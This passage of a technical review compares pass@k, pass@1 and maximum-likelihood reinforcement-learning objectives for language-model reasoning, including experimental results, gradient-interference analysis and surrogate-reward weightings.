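| 7 | +0.38 / −2.65 | 5.3 | 0 / 0 | 0 |

Under pass@1 training, the total advantage of the correct responses peaks when half the responses are correct. It is the same for a problem solved in one of eight attempts as for one solved in seven of eight. Under pass@4 training, the total peaks at two correct responses out of eight. A second success roughly halves the advantage of each correct response but doubles their number, so the total rises slightly. From the third success on, most sets of four responses already contain a success, and the advantage of each correct response falls faster than their number grows.

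Every total in the pass@4 column is smaller than the corresponding pass@1 total. Pass@k training therefore mostly stops pushing on easy problems, and doesn't push harder on difficult ones in absolute terms.

For groups of 32 responses, Chen and colleagues report that the curve for pass@8 training peaks at 25% accuracy. Their formula puts the peak at 25% for k = 4 and 12.5% for k = 8, so they probably stated the wrong k. The conclusion that the peak moves towards harder problems holds for either value of k.

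### Mazes and puzzles

The experiments used a variant of GRPO with 32 responses per prompt and no KL penalty or entropy bonus. In the maze task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct read a maze drawn in text characters and had to write out a path as a string of moves. The training mazes measured from 9×9 to 15×15 and the test mazes from 7×7 to 21×21. Averages over the test sizes, in percent:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@k |
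|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 13.9 | 14.4 |
| pass@k, fixed sets | 12.7 | 24.7 |
| pass@k, bootstrap sets | 16.8 | 26.7 |
| pass@k, closed form | 47.7 | 65.0 |

After pass@1 training, extra attempts were almost useless because the policy kept repeating itself. The closed form more than tripled single-sample accuracy, much as PKPO did on the ARC puzzles where ordinary training had stalled. The gain from replacing bootstrap sets with the closed form is surprisingly large for a change that should only remove noise. The two versions also differ in scale, since the bootstrap sums a response's set advantages while the closed form averages them. The table has no error bars, so it is hard to say how much of the difference a second run would reproduce.

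The main results come from Enigmata, a collection of 36 kinds of synthetic puzzle that includes ciphers, arithmetic, grids and graphs. Chen and colleagues also trained Seed1.5-VL-Small, an internal ByteDance model that reads images, and tested it on two sets of questions with pictures, MathVision and MMMU. For mathematics they trained two Llama models and two Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and averaged the scores over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the two halves of OlymMATH, an olympiad-level benchmark. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@k, in percent:

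| Model and test | Untrained | pass@1 training | pass@k training | pass@k, then pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Enigmata | 4.7 / 10.1 | 12.9 / 21.3 | 17.9 / 29.8 | 30.8 / 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Enigmata | 10.9 / 21.6 | 45.2 / 56.0 | 44.5 / 57.4 | 46.8 / 57.9 |
| Seed1.5-VL-Small, images | 62.9 / 76.4 | 63.7 / 78.9 | 63.0 / 80.0 | 64.4 / 80.7 |
| Llama3.2-3B, mathematics | 1.1 / 10.8 | 5.1 / 10.9 | 5.0 / 15.4 | 5.5 / 14.0 |
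| Llama3.1-8B, mathematics | 1.0 / 9.3 | 2.0 / 12.5 | 3.0 / 17.0 | 3.3 / 13.3 |
| R1-distilled 1.5B, mathematics | 12.6 / 35.1 | 21.2 / 48.7 | 20.9 / 52.9 | 24.2 / 52.2 |
| R1-distilled 7B, mathematics | 24.6 / 54.9 | 28.8 / 57.6 | 29.0 / 60.9 | 31.4 / 58.6 |

The most striking result is the 7B model's on Enigmata, where the two-stage recipe gave more than twice the single-sample accuracy of pass@1 training. Chen and colleagues note that this also exceeds Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 22.7%, but the comparison is not very informative because the 7B model had trained on Enigmata puzzles. The effect is clearest on ciphers, where the 7B model scored 1.2% after pass@1 training, 14.0% after pass@k training and 96.9% after both stages. The 32B model reached 95.8% with pass@1 training alone. The smaller model seems to have been stuck on a skill it could learn, while the larger one never got stuck. That would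 explain why the recipe gained 17.9 points at 7B and only 1.6 at 32B.

The second stage did not help on every task. On sequential puzzles, it lowered the 7B model's pass@1 from 14.1% to 10.6% and its pass@k from 18.3% to 12.9%.

Some of the benefit carried over to other tests. After training, the 7B model's scores were:

| Test | Untrained | pass@1 training | pass@k training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2.4 / 4.8 | 3.3 / 3.8 | 4.0 / 5.3 |
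| KORBench | 36.5 / 45.9 | 37.7 / 45.6 | 47.7 / 63.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 4.2 / 15.8 | 5.4 / 19.1 | 7.1 / 22.4 |

Chen and colleagues count ARC-AGI-1 as in-domain and KORBench and AIME 2025 as out-of-domain. KORBench tests reasoning under unfamiliar rules, and its puzzles are closer to Enigmata than competition mathematics is, so the 10-point gain there shows only moderate transfer. AIME 2025 has just 30 problems, so the 1.7-point gain is weak evidence.

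### Whether pass@1 is unharmed

Chen and colleagues claim that pass@k training improves pass@k "while not harming Pass@1 scores". This is nearly right for their experiments. On Enigmata, pass@1 rose clearly at 7B, but at 32B it was 0.7 points lower than after pass@1 training, with declines in six of the seven puzzle families. The average for Seed1.5-VL-Small was also 0.7 points lower. On MathVision, that model scored 53.9% after pass@k training, compared with 55.3% after pass@1 training and 54.6% before any training. Two of the four mathematics models lost a few tenths of a point.

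Any one of these falls could be noise, but at 32B most of the changes are in the same direction. The falls are smaller than the 1.5 to 4 point losses that Walder and Karkhanis measured. Across models, pass@k training improved single-sample accuracy where pass@1 training had made little progress, and slightly reduced it where pass@1 training had worked well. One possible cause is interference between prompts that share the same parameters, which the next section discusses.

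Pass@k training raised average pass@k above the untrained model's in every row of the main table. On some individual benchmarks, however, pass@k still fell, though by less than with pass@1 training. On the easier half of OlymMATH, the untrained Llama3.2-3B had a pass@k of 14.4%. Pass@1 training lowered this to 4.0%, pass@k training to 8.8%, and the two-stage recipe to 7.7%. On Enigmata's logic puzzles, the same model's pass@k fell from 44.3% to 27.0% with pass@1 training, 31.0% with pass@k training, and 27.7% with the two-stage recipe.

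These losses appeared at small k. The tables omit k, but Chen and colleagues describe drawing only 8 responses per question on every task except mazes, where they drew 32. Some AIME scores are impossible with 8 responses to each of 30 problems, so they may have drawn more there. The experiments do not test whether pass@k training prevents the losses that appear only at tens or hundreds of attempts.

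### What the second stage adds

The gains from the two-stage recipe could simply come from longer training. The paper's text and tables don't give step counts for either stage or describe a pass@1 run of the same total length. The training history is also a little unclear. In the introduction, Chen and colleagues describe applying pass@k training to a model already trained with pass@1, while the tables list it as applied to the untrained model.

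Extra training steps probably do not explain the 7B result on Enigmata. In the baseline runs, pass@1 training improved early and then stalled, so more of it would have had to break the plateau and then add 18 points. Extra steps could easily explain the smaller gains. Chen and colleagues ran the whole recipe a second time on the 1.5B distilled model, and pass@1 rose again, from 24.2% to 25.7%. The model was still benefiting from additional training, which may partly explain its 3-point lead over a single stage of pass@1 training. A pass@1 run with the same number of steps would settle the question.

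In mathematics, the second stage of pass@1 training lowered pass@k by 0.7 to 3.7 points in all four models, as one would expect from returning to the ordinary objective. Pass@k still stayed above the level that pass@1 training alone had reached. On Enigmata and the image questions, pass@k mostly rose in the second stage, probably because those models were still learning to solve new problems. The best length for the second stage may therefore depend on the task, but the paper does not test different lengths.

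### What produces the gain

Pass@k training sometimes rewards incorrect responses. To test whether rewarding errors is itself useful, perhaps by keeping the policy random, Chen and colleagues ran pass@1 training with 10%, 30% or 50% of the incorrect responses marked as correct. Both pass@1 and pass@k got worse as this share rose, and they kept falling as training went on.

As the number of correct responses in a group rises, the average gap in advantage between correct and incorrect responses grows under random flipping but shrinks under pass@k training. In a group of eight where exactly half of the incorrect responses get a reward of 1, the gap is 1.03 with two correct responses and 1.51 with six. Under pass@4 training, it falls from 0.70 to 0. Flipping also produces updates on prompts where every response is wrong, and these updates are pure noise. The control rules out that rewarding errors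 helps by itself, but it leaves open whether credit for errors helps when it depends on difficulty.

Entropy regularisation, which rewards randomness directly, did not match pass@k training either. The model collapsed with a coefficient of 0.005, and its performance declined over training with 0.001 or 0.003. Compared with pass@1 training, pass@k training kept entropy higher without any such bonus, and entropy began to rise around step 200. The incorrect responses to maze problems also contained a larger share of different answers.

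On mazes, runs with k = 4, 8 and 16 all reached a high training reward, but larger values of k took longer. Chen and colleagues attribute this to smaller advantages. With 32 responses, the formula gives a total weight of at most about 10 for k = 4, 5 for k = 8 and 2 for k = 16, compared with 32 for pass@1 training. Raising the learning rate from 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻⁶ made the k = 8 run learn faster than the k = 4 run, so a larger k need not be slow, though k = 4 might also have benefited from a higher learning rate.

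They then changed the advantages by hand to find out which feature of the weighting matters. Setting the advantages on easy problems to zero under pass@1 training only delayed the plateau. Reducing the advantages gradually as problems became easier kept the training reward rising, and placing the peak of the weighting at harder problems made it rise sooner. Moving the peak to problems with one success in 32 attempts sped up early gains in pass@k but slowed those in pass@1.

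Their most interesting variant mixes the two kinds of advantage according to the number c of correct responses:

advantage = (c/n) × (pass@k advantage) + (1 − c/n) × (pass@1 advantage)

For n = 8 and k = 4, a correct response gets +2.44 if it is the only one, +0.56 if there are four and +0.05 if there are seven. Hard problems keep the large updates of pass@1 training, while updates on easy problems shrink toward zero, as in pass@k training. On Enigmata, this variant beat plain pass@k training on both pass@1 and pass@8. Another variant used pass@1 advantages for the half of the problems with the most random responses and pass@k advantages for the rest, and it also did better than either objective alone.

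These results suggest that much of the benefit comes from not updating on easy problems, and that following the pass@k gradient closely matters less. This agrees with Yuan and colleagues' account of overtraining, but their argument implies restricting training further, because pass@4 training with eight responses still updates on problems the policy solves half the time.

### The same advantages without a verifier

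A later experiment shows how much the method depends on reliable labels. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, applied the closed-form advantages in test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), where there is no verifier and the policy's most common answer stands in for the correct one. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@16, in percent:

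| Test | Untrained | TTRL | TTRL with pass@k advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 10.4 / 35.5 | 10.8 / 14.9 | 11.6 / 27.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.8 / 31.6 | 3.3 / 17.6 | 8.5 / 24.6 |
| AMC | 39.0 / 73.3 | 42.2 / 60.0 | 47.1 / 72.1 |

The pass@k advantages improved on ordinary TTRL in all six comparisons, but pass@16 remained below the base model's on all three tests. Li and colleagues attribute this to the majority-vote labels. Pass@k training gives most weight to problems on which few responses count as correct, and when few responses agree, the most common answer is often wrong. With the same objective, the standard deviation of response length stayed between 800 and 1,500 tokens when training used true labels, but fell to between 400 and 650 with majority-vote labels.

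Li and colleagues reused the two-stage idea after adding a self-checking step and a bonus for correct responses of unusual length, but they used different labels, so this does not replicate the original result. A second stage on pass@1 raised their average over AIME 2024, MATH500 and the science benchmark GPQA from 46.6% to 50.5%, compared with 48.0% for GRPO trained on true answers. They describe the second stage only as brief and report only pass@1 after it, so its effect on coverage is unknown.

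## Why training on pass@k can lower pass@1

In the Gemma and Llama experiments of Walder and Karkhanis, training for pass@8 cost 1.5 to 4 points of single-sample accuracy. This is puzzling, because on any single problem the two objectives agree. With p again the policy's success probability on a problem, the gradient of pass@k (the direction in which a change of the parameters raises it fastest) is

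gradient of pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) × gradient of p

Pass@1 is p itself, so the gradient of pass@k on a problem is the gradient of pass@1 times a factor that is never negative. A small update that raises pass@k on one problem therefore can't lower pass@1 on it. Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, proves this relation and concludes that pass@k is a poor training objective. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, use the same relation to explain the loss of pass@1. Training averages the gradients of many problems, and the factor differs from one problem to the next.

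### What the factor changes

The factor weights each problem. For k = 8, the weight is 5.6 at p = 0.05, 0.06 at p = 0.5 and 0.0000008 at p = 0.9. Under pass@1 every problem has a weight of 1, and the pass@8 weight falls below that once p exceeds about 0.26. Training for pass@8 therefore shifts effort from problems the policy solves fairly often to problems it rarely solves.

The factor does not favour variety among the correct solutions to one problem. Suppose a policy has three possible responses to a problem: a correct solution by algebra with probability 0.3, a correct solution by enumeration with probability 0.1, and a wrong answer with probability 0.6. Let each response have its own adjustable score, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores. The gradient of p with respect to a response's score is then its probability times (reward − p):

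| Response | Probability | Gradient of pass@1 | Gradient of pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, correct | 0.3 | +0.18 | +0.040 |
| Enumeration, correct | 0.1 | +0.06 | +0.013 |
| Wrong answer | 0.6 | −0.24 | −0.054 |

Both objectives raise the algebra solution's score three times as fast as the enumeration solution's. A pass@1 step of size 1 increases algebra's share of the correct solutions from 75% to 77%, as does a pass@8 step about 4.5 times as large. On a single problem, pass@k training therefore reduces the rarer method's share as much as pass@1 training does for the same gain in p. Unlike pass@1 training, however, it nearly stops once p is high. This may be why policies trained on pass@k kept a higher entropy in the experiments of Walder and Karkhanis and of Chen and colleagues.

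### Prompt interference

A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that helps with one problem can hurt on another. Barakat and colleagues measure this by the dot product of the two problems' gradients:

κ(x, x′) = ∇p(x) · ∇p(x′)

Here ∇p(x) is the gradient of the success probability on problem x. After a small step of size η along ∇p(x), the success probability on x′ changes by about η × κ(x, x′). If κ is negative, the two problems interfere negatively, meaning that raising the success probability on one this way lowers it on the other.

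Their toy example shows how this can happen. Two prompts have almost identical features but require opposite answers, and the policy solves the first with probability 0.86 and the second with probability 0.10. Because the features are so similar, making the correct answer to the second prompt more likely also makes it more likely on the first, where that answer is wrong. One large step along the pass@10 gradient raises average pass@10 from 0.83 to 0.95 and lowers average pass@1 from 0.48 to 0.46.

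For a whole set of problems, let G_1 be the average of the pass@1 gradients and G_k the average of the pass@k gradients. The agreement score of a problem is

a(x) = ∇p(x) · G_1

A positive score means that improving this problem also tends to improve average pass@1, and a negative score means that it tends to lower it. The scores average to |G_1|², so they cannot all be negative. With w(x) for the pass@k weight of problem x,

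G_k · G_1 = average of w(x)a(x) = (average of w) × |G_1|² + cov(w, a)

If this product is negative, a small enough step along the pass@k gradient lowers pass@1. The first term on the right is never negative, so the product is negative only when the covariance is negative and large enough to outweigh the first term. This means that the problems with the largest weights must tend to be those whose improvement lowers average pass@1.

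Take two problems with k = 8. The policy solves the easy one with probability 0.9 and the hard one with probability 0.05, and their gradients are (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0.2). The weights are

easy: 8 × 0.1⁷ = 0.0000008

hard: 8 × 0.95⁷ ≈ 5.59

The average pass@1 gradient is (0.25, 0.10), and the average pass@8 gradient is about (−1.40, 0.56). Their dot product is −0.29, and the angle between them is about 136 degrees. The covariance formula gives the same dot product. The agreement scores are 0.25 and −0.105, the first term is 2.79 × 0.0725 ≈ 0.20, and the covariance is −0.50.

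The next table shows the effect of one small step along each gradient. Both steps have the same length, and the success probabilities change linearly:

| | p, easy | p, hard | Average pass@1 | Average pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.475 | 0.668 |
| After a pass@1 step | 0.914 | 0.044 | 0.479 | 0.652 |
| After a pass@8 step | 0.886 | 0.058 | 0.472 | 0.690 |

The pass@8 step makes the model somewhat less reliable on the easy problem and better on the hard one. The pass@1 step does the opposite and lowers pass@8. Interference can therefore also explain how a model loses coverage during ordinary training on problems that rarely contribute to its updates.

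The conflict depends on the direction of the hard problem's gradient. If that gradient were (0.5, 0.2), both agreement scores would be positive, and pass@k training would raise pass@1 for every k. This may explain why Walder and Karkhanis saw no trade-off on the ARC puzzles. Nearly all of those puzzles were hard for the model, so the problems with large pass@k weights also made up most of the average.

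With the original gradients, the conflict appears as soon as the hard problem's weight is more than 0.25/0.105 ≈ 2.4 times the easy problem's, and this already holds at k = 2. Barakat and colleagues derive a general threshold for the case where every strongly interfering problem has a success probability of at most ε and every other problem has at least δ > ε:

k* = 1 + log[(1 − q)G² / (qm)] / log[(1 − ε) / (1 − δ)]

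Here q is the share of interfering problems, whose agreement scores are −m or lower, and G² is an upper limit on any agreement score. A conflict is certain for k above k*. This result assumes that problems separate neatly by difficulty, which the paper acknowledges may not be true of real problems. The covariance formula does not need this assumption.

Pass@k training can also give a lower pass@1 than ordinary training even when the gradients don't conflict. Suppose the two gradients were (1, 0) and (0, 0.2), so that neither problem affects the other. A step of length 0.015 along the pass@1 gradient would raise average pass@1 by 0.76 percentage points, while an equally long step along the pass@8 gradient would raise it by 0.15 points. The pass@8 policy falls behind because its training gives the easy problem little weight. Walder and Karkhanis compared their policies with ones trained at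 k = 1, so the lower pass@1 they found doesn't show that the gradients conflicted. A fall below the starting model's pass@1 would be stronger evidence of conflict.

### Gradient measurements on two distilled models

Barakat and colleagues looked for conflicting gradients in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. They sampled 2,000 problems from MATH and drew 32 responses to each. They kept only the problems that a model solved very often or very rarely, and computed gradients only for the model's final hidden layer.

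| | Llama-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problems kept | 86, success below 10% | 29, success below 5% |
| Easy problems kept | 464, success above 85% | 627, success above 85% |
| Mean agreement, equal weights | +0.0028 | +0.030 |
| Mean agreement, pass@k weights | −0.0011 | −0.27 |
| Dot product of the average gradients | −0.613 | −181 |

The hard problems mostly had negative agreement scores and the easy ones positive scores. Weighting by pass@k turned the average negative in both models, even though the easy problems far outnumbered the hard ones. For Llama-8B, the dot product stayed negative under every combination of difficulty thresholds tested, ranging from −0.49 to −0.65. The two models' dot products can't be compared in size, because they depend on the scale of each model's gradients.

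These measurements are a stress test and provide little evidence of how common conflicts are in ordinary training. The reported weights for Llama's hard problems, roughly 12, 4 and 1, are consistent with one, two and three successes in 32 attempts at k = 32, much larger than the k of 4 or 8 typical in training. The filter also removed about 70% of the problems, including all those of middling difficulty. Removing these has little effect on the average at k = 32, where a problem with p = 0.25 would have a weight of only 0.004. But at k = 8 the same problem would have a weight of 1.07, and including problems like it could easily change the sign of the average.

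Their interference estimates on programming problems are noisy. With Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on HumanEval, 5.6% of problem pairs interfered negatively, and with Llama-3.1-8B on 60 MBPP problems, 23.3% did. But the model solved both problems in the most strongly interfering HumanEval pair in every sample. If its true success probability on a problem were exactly 1, that probability would be at its maximum, so its gradient would be zero and the problem could not interfere with any other. The true probabilities may be slightly below 1, but much of the measured conflict in that pair is probably sampling noise.

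### Five training runs without a control

An actual training experiment avoids the filter and the restriction to one layer. Barakat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 in five independent runs of 500 steps, each on 2,000 MATH problems. They updated only small adapter matrices added to the model's layers, a method called LoRA. At each checkpoint they drew 32 responses to each of the 500 held-out problems in MATH-500 and measured the angle between the two average gradients over all the trainable parameters. A cosine below zero means that the gradients conflict:

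| Step | pass@1, % | pass@8, % | Cosine between gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1 | 83.8 | +0.03 |
| 125 | 69.8 | 84.5 | −0.07 |
| 250 | 69.2 | 85.0 | −0.15 |
| 375 | 68.5 | 85.0 | −0.13 |
| 500 | 67.7 | 85.5 | −0.25 |

Pass@1 fell by 2.40 points and pass@8 rose by 1.65, with 95% confidence intervals of about ±0.5 points. This is the stronger kind of evidence because the model ended below its own starting accuracy. The cosine was slightly positive at first, so there was no sign of conflict on the unfiltered problems before training. It was negative at every later checkpoint, while pass@1 kept falling.

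A run trained for pass@1 with the same settings would make the result much easier to interpret. If pass@1 rose in that run, the pass@8 objective would be the likely cause of the fall. If pass@1 fell there too, the cause might be the learning rate, the adapters or the choice of training problems. The run would also show how much of the gain in pass@8 comes from training for pass@8, since ordinary training might also raise it. If the cosine turned negative under ordinary training too, a negative cosine would be weaker evidence that interference caused the fall in pass@1. If the theory is right, that fall should come mainly from problems the model already solved often, but averages over all 500 problems cannot confirm this.

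*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* includes a small experiment with a control. The researchers trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on arithmetic questions of the form a × b + c × d, with eight responses per question. They varied the target k from 1, the ordinary GRPO control, to 5. Raising k improved accuracy over many attempts and reduced it over few, with each increase bringing a smaller gain. The trade-off appeared even though all the questions had the same form. The loss in accuracy over few attempts is relative to ordinary training and could come from neglect of easy questions alone.

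### Yu's case against pass@k as an objective

Yu argues that pass@k is useful for diagnosis but unsuitable for training. When pass@k is much higher than pass@1, the policy can produce correct solutions but is unlikely to do so in a single attempt. As a training objective, pass@k adds no new search direction on any problem, and in his analysis its training signal vanishes both when the policy almost never succeeds and when it almost always does.

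The claim about search directions holds for each problem separately, but training uses the average over problems, and the two-problem example shows that the claim fails for that average.

A group without a correct response gives no reward signal under either pass@k or pass@1, so the missing signal at low p isn't specific to pass@k. When a correct response appears, pass@k gives the problem up to k times as much weight as pass@1. This gives pass@k a modest advantage at low p, but it can't produce the first correct response, as Qu and colleagues found on nearly unsolvable problems.

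The loss of signal on problems the policy already solves fairly well is specific to pass@k. At p = 0.6 and k = 8, the weight is 0.013, about 1% of the weight under pass@1 training. This hardly matters to a user who can check eight attempts, because pass@8 is already 0.999, but a user who needs one reliable answer still faces a 40% failure rate that the objective does almost nothing to reduce. This is Yu's best argument, and it applies with or without interference between problems.

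He also proves a theorem about exploration. Suppose a problem has two correct methods, and the policy uses the second with probability below ε. The chance that k samples include the second method is then at most about kε, or 8% for k = 8 and ε = 0.01. When none of the samples use the second method, the update reinforces the first. As p approaches 1, the gap between pass@k and pass@1 closes.

The theorem describes a real risk, but it is weak evidence against pass@k in particular. The update in the proof makes the sampled responses more likely but omits the pass@k weight. With that weight, reinforcement of the first method would fade as p approached 1, while under pass@1 the weight stays at 1. The gap closes because the policy now solves the problem nearly every time, which isn't harmful in itself. The second method matters if some other problem requires it, and neither objective rewards keeping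 it.

Yu is therefore right that pass@k does not reward exploration as such, and that it is risky to use as the only objective when single-sample accuracy matters. But his paper contains no experiments, and its argument does not show that reweighting problems is useless. The ARC and Enigmata results from earlier sections are direct evidence that reweighting can help a good deal.

### Maximum likelihood instead of a single k

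One remedy is to keep a large weight on hard problems without dropping the easy ones. Chen and colleagues did this over two stages, returning to ordinary training in the second. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* does it within a single objective. Its method, MaxRL, maximises the average of log p instead of the average of p.

The logarithm has a simple relation to pass@k. The standard series for log(1 − u), with u = 1 − p, gives

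log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

The term with exponent k is the probability that k attempts all fail, divided by k. Differentiating this term gives (1 − p)^(k−1) × ∇p, which is the gradient of pass@k divided by k. Therefore

∇ log p = ∇pass@1 + ∇pass@2 / 2 + ∇pass@3 / 3 + …

The weights 1, (1 − p), (1 − p)² and so on form a geometric series that sums to 1/p, so a problem with p = 0.05 gets a weight of 20 and one with p = 0.9 gets 1.11. The pass@1 term keeps every problem's weight at or above 1.

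A group of N responses cannot provide the whole series, but it can provide the first N terms. The estimate is the average log-probability gradient of the correct responses, or zero if there are none. A group contains a success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, and given a success the average has expected value ∇p/p. The expected update is therefore

[1 − (1 − p)^N] / p × ∇p

The fraction is the sum of the first N terms of the geometric series. With N = 8, the weight is 6.7 at p = 0.05 and 1.11 at p = 0.9. Increasing the group size brings the objective closer to log p, whereas under ordinary training a larger group only reduces noise.

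To reduce noise, MaxRL also subtracts the average gradient of all the responses, which gives each response an advantage of

A_i = (r_i − mean reward) / mean reward

MaxRL subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by that mean, while GRPO divides by the standard deviation. With one success in eight responses, MaxRL gives the correct response an advantage of +7 and each incorrect one −1. With four successes, the advantages are +1 and −1, and with seven they are +0.14 and −1. The absolute advantages in these three cases add up to 14, 8 and 2 for MaxRL, and to 5.3, 8 and 5.3 for GRPO. Groups without a success receive no update. Because of this rule, subtracting the mean removes the last term of the sum, so the practical version of MaxRL follows the first N − 1 terms in expectation.

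The first experiment tested the approximation on image classification, where log p can be computed exactly. A ResNet-50 network received a reward of 1 for predicting the correct ImageNet category. Training on the mean reward made almost no progress, even with 1,024 samples per image. MaxRL approached exact maximum-likelihood training as the number of samples grew.

In a second test, the researchers trained a small transformer on a million different mazes. With 4 responses per maze, MaxRL did better at every k they measured than a mean-reward method with 128. With 16, MaxRL beat GRPO with 128.

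The GSM8K experiment is closer to the conditions in which coverage usually shrinks. A 360-million-parameter model trained on the same word problems for up to 50 epochs. GRPO and the mean-reward method reached their best pass@1 after about 10 epochs, and their pass@k fell substantially with longer training. MaxRL learned more slowly at first, overtook both on pass@1 at around 30 epochs, and kept its pass@k above the starting model's for much of the run.

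The largest experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base for 1,000 steps on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 responses per problem. The tests were AIME 2025 and BeyondAIME, with up to 4,096 attempts per problem, and MATH-500 and Minerva, with up to 512. In seven of the eight combinations of model and test, MaxRL improved pass@k over both the base model and the GRPO-trained one. It needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same coverage, assuming a perfect verifier, and its pass@1 was similar or better.

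The MaxRL experiments give better evidence on coverage than the pass@k experiments, because they include the base models and extend to very large k. They also show that giving hard problems extra weight need not reduce pass@1. At this scale, however, MaxRL was compared only with GRPO, so the results don't show whether it would beat training for pass@8. MaxRL also handles only right-or-wrong rewards.

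### Every weighting as a surrogate reward

GRPO, pass@k training and MaxRL all multiply the gradient of p by some function of p. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in March 2026, shows how to recover the objective behind such a function. Suppose an algorithm multiplies the average log-probability gradient of the correct responses by ω₊(p) and subtracts that of the incorrect responses multiplied by ω₋(p). With large groups, it then maximises a surrogate reward F(p) whose slope is

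F′(p) = ω₊(p)/p + ω₋(p)/(1 − p)

For GRPO, both multipliers are √(p(1 − p)), so the slope is 1/√(p(1 − p)) and the surrogate is F(p) = 2 arcsin √p. GRPO therefore maximises an increasing function of pass@1 rather than pass@1 itself. The advantages used by Chen and colleagues correspond to the surrogate (2/k) arcsin √(pass@k).

The slope is the weight of a problem, so it can replace w in the covariance formula of Barakat and colleagues. The table gives the weights for three levels of difficulty, with k = 8 where a method needs it. The last column divides the weight at p = 0.05 by the weight at p = 0.9:

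| Method | Surrogate reward F(p) | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 4.6 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| MaxRL, first 8 terms | series for log p, cut at k = 8 | 6.7 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 6.1 |
| GRPO with entropy term | 2 arcsin √p + H(p) | 7.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| Skew-R | arcsin √p + √(p(1 − p)) | 4.4 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 13 |
| Full maximum likelihood | log p | 20 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 18 |
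| Chen and colleagues | (1/4) arcsin √(pass@8) | 1.5 | 0.13 | 0.001 | about 1,500 |
| PKPO | pass@8 | 5.6 | 0.06 | 0.0000008 | about 7 million |

The higher the ratio, the less interference it takes to lower pass@1. In the two-problem example, the conflict begins at a ratio of 2.4, so every method in the table except the mean reward and GRPO would lower pass@1. If the hard problem's agreement score were −0.02 instead of −0.105, the conflict would begin at 12.5. The truncated version of MaxRL would then raise pass@1, while the two pass@8 methods would still lower it. Interference can therefore lower pass@1 under MaxRL too, but it has to be stronger than under pass@k training.

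Skew-R multiplies GRPO's advantages by the share of incorrect responses in the group. The result is close to the mixture of pass@1 and pass@k advantages that worked best for Chen and colleagues. With one success in eight and k = 4, the correct response gets an advantage of +2.44 under the mixture and +2.32 under Skew-R. Skew-R's weighting adds the term √(p(1 − p)) to GRPO's surrogate objective, where p is the success rate. This term is largest at p = 0.5, so it acts as a regulariser that weakens the push towards perfect success on the training problems, although the full surrogate still peaks at p = 1. Kimi 1.5's training used a similar weighting, sampling each problem in proportion to its failure rate.

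Researchers can also work in reverse by choosing any smooth F and multiplying GRPO's advantages by F′(p)√(p(1 − p)), using the group's success rate for p. The entropy version in the table uses this method with H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). In the arithmetic experiment, it had better pass@1 than the variants trained for pass@2 or pass@3, but worse accuracy over many attempts. We would expect this trade-off from the weights, but one synthetic task and a very small model provide only weak evidence for it.

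The surrogate describes an algorithm only in the limit of large groups. With eight responses per question, two estimators with the same surrogate performed differently. The unbiased estimator did better with a target of k = 2, and the biased one did better with a target of k = 3 when evaluated over many attempts.

An objective that is a function of p also cannot account for interference, because two problems with the same success rate get the same weight even if training on one raises average pass@1 and training on the other lowers it. Barakat and colleagues suggest reducing the weight of problems with negative agreement scores, capping the pass@k weights, or modifying updates that would lower pass@1. They have not tested any of these, and the first would require gradient measurements during training. No choice of F can favour a rare correct solution over a common one either, since both contribute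 to the same p, so favouring the rare one requires a reward that depends on which correct response the policy produced.

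## The unlikeliness reward in formal theorem proving

In June 2025, He and colleagues proposed the unlikeliness reward. It gives less reward to correct proofs that the policy was already likely to write, so rarer correct proofs get more of the credit. They published the work that November at EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

### Proofs that cannot pass by luck

The experiments with the unlikeliness reward used Lean, where the policy receives a formal theorem statement and writes a proof that the software checks step by step. The policy can't get reward through a lucky guess, so the objection that Wen and colleagues raised about final answers in ordinary mathematics doesn't apply.

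A proportional increase in a problem's success probability raises pass@k most when that probability is near 1/k (see the first section). He et al. assumed a 20% increase because GRPO's clipping stops a correct response from contributing to the update once its probability has risen by that much. To improve pass@128, training therefore has to raise the success rate on theorems that the policy proves about once in 128 attempts. A group of 32 attempts at such a theorem contains a proof only 22% of the time.

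### Rank bias

Ordinary GRPO substantially raised their Lean prover's pass@k for k from 1 to 16 but left it below the starting model's at large k. To find out why, He and colleagues took the first 800 training problems and ranked the sampled attempts at each from most to least probable under the starting model. For each rank, they calculated the "uplift rate", the share of correct proofs whose probability training had raised. If 50 problems have a correct proof at rank 30 and training raised the probability of 5 of those proofs, the uplift rate at rank 30 is 10%.

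GRPO usually raised the probability of the most likely correct proofs and almost never raised that of the least likely ones. He and colleagues attribute the crossing pass@k curves to this rank bias. They counted how often the probability rose instead of averaging the size of the increases because the raw probability ratios contained extreme outliers.

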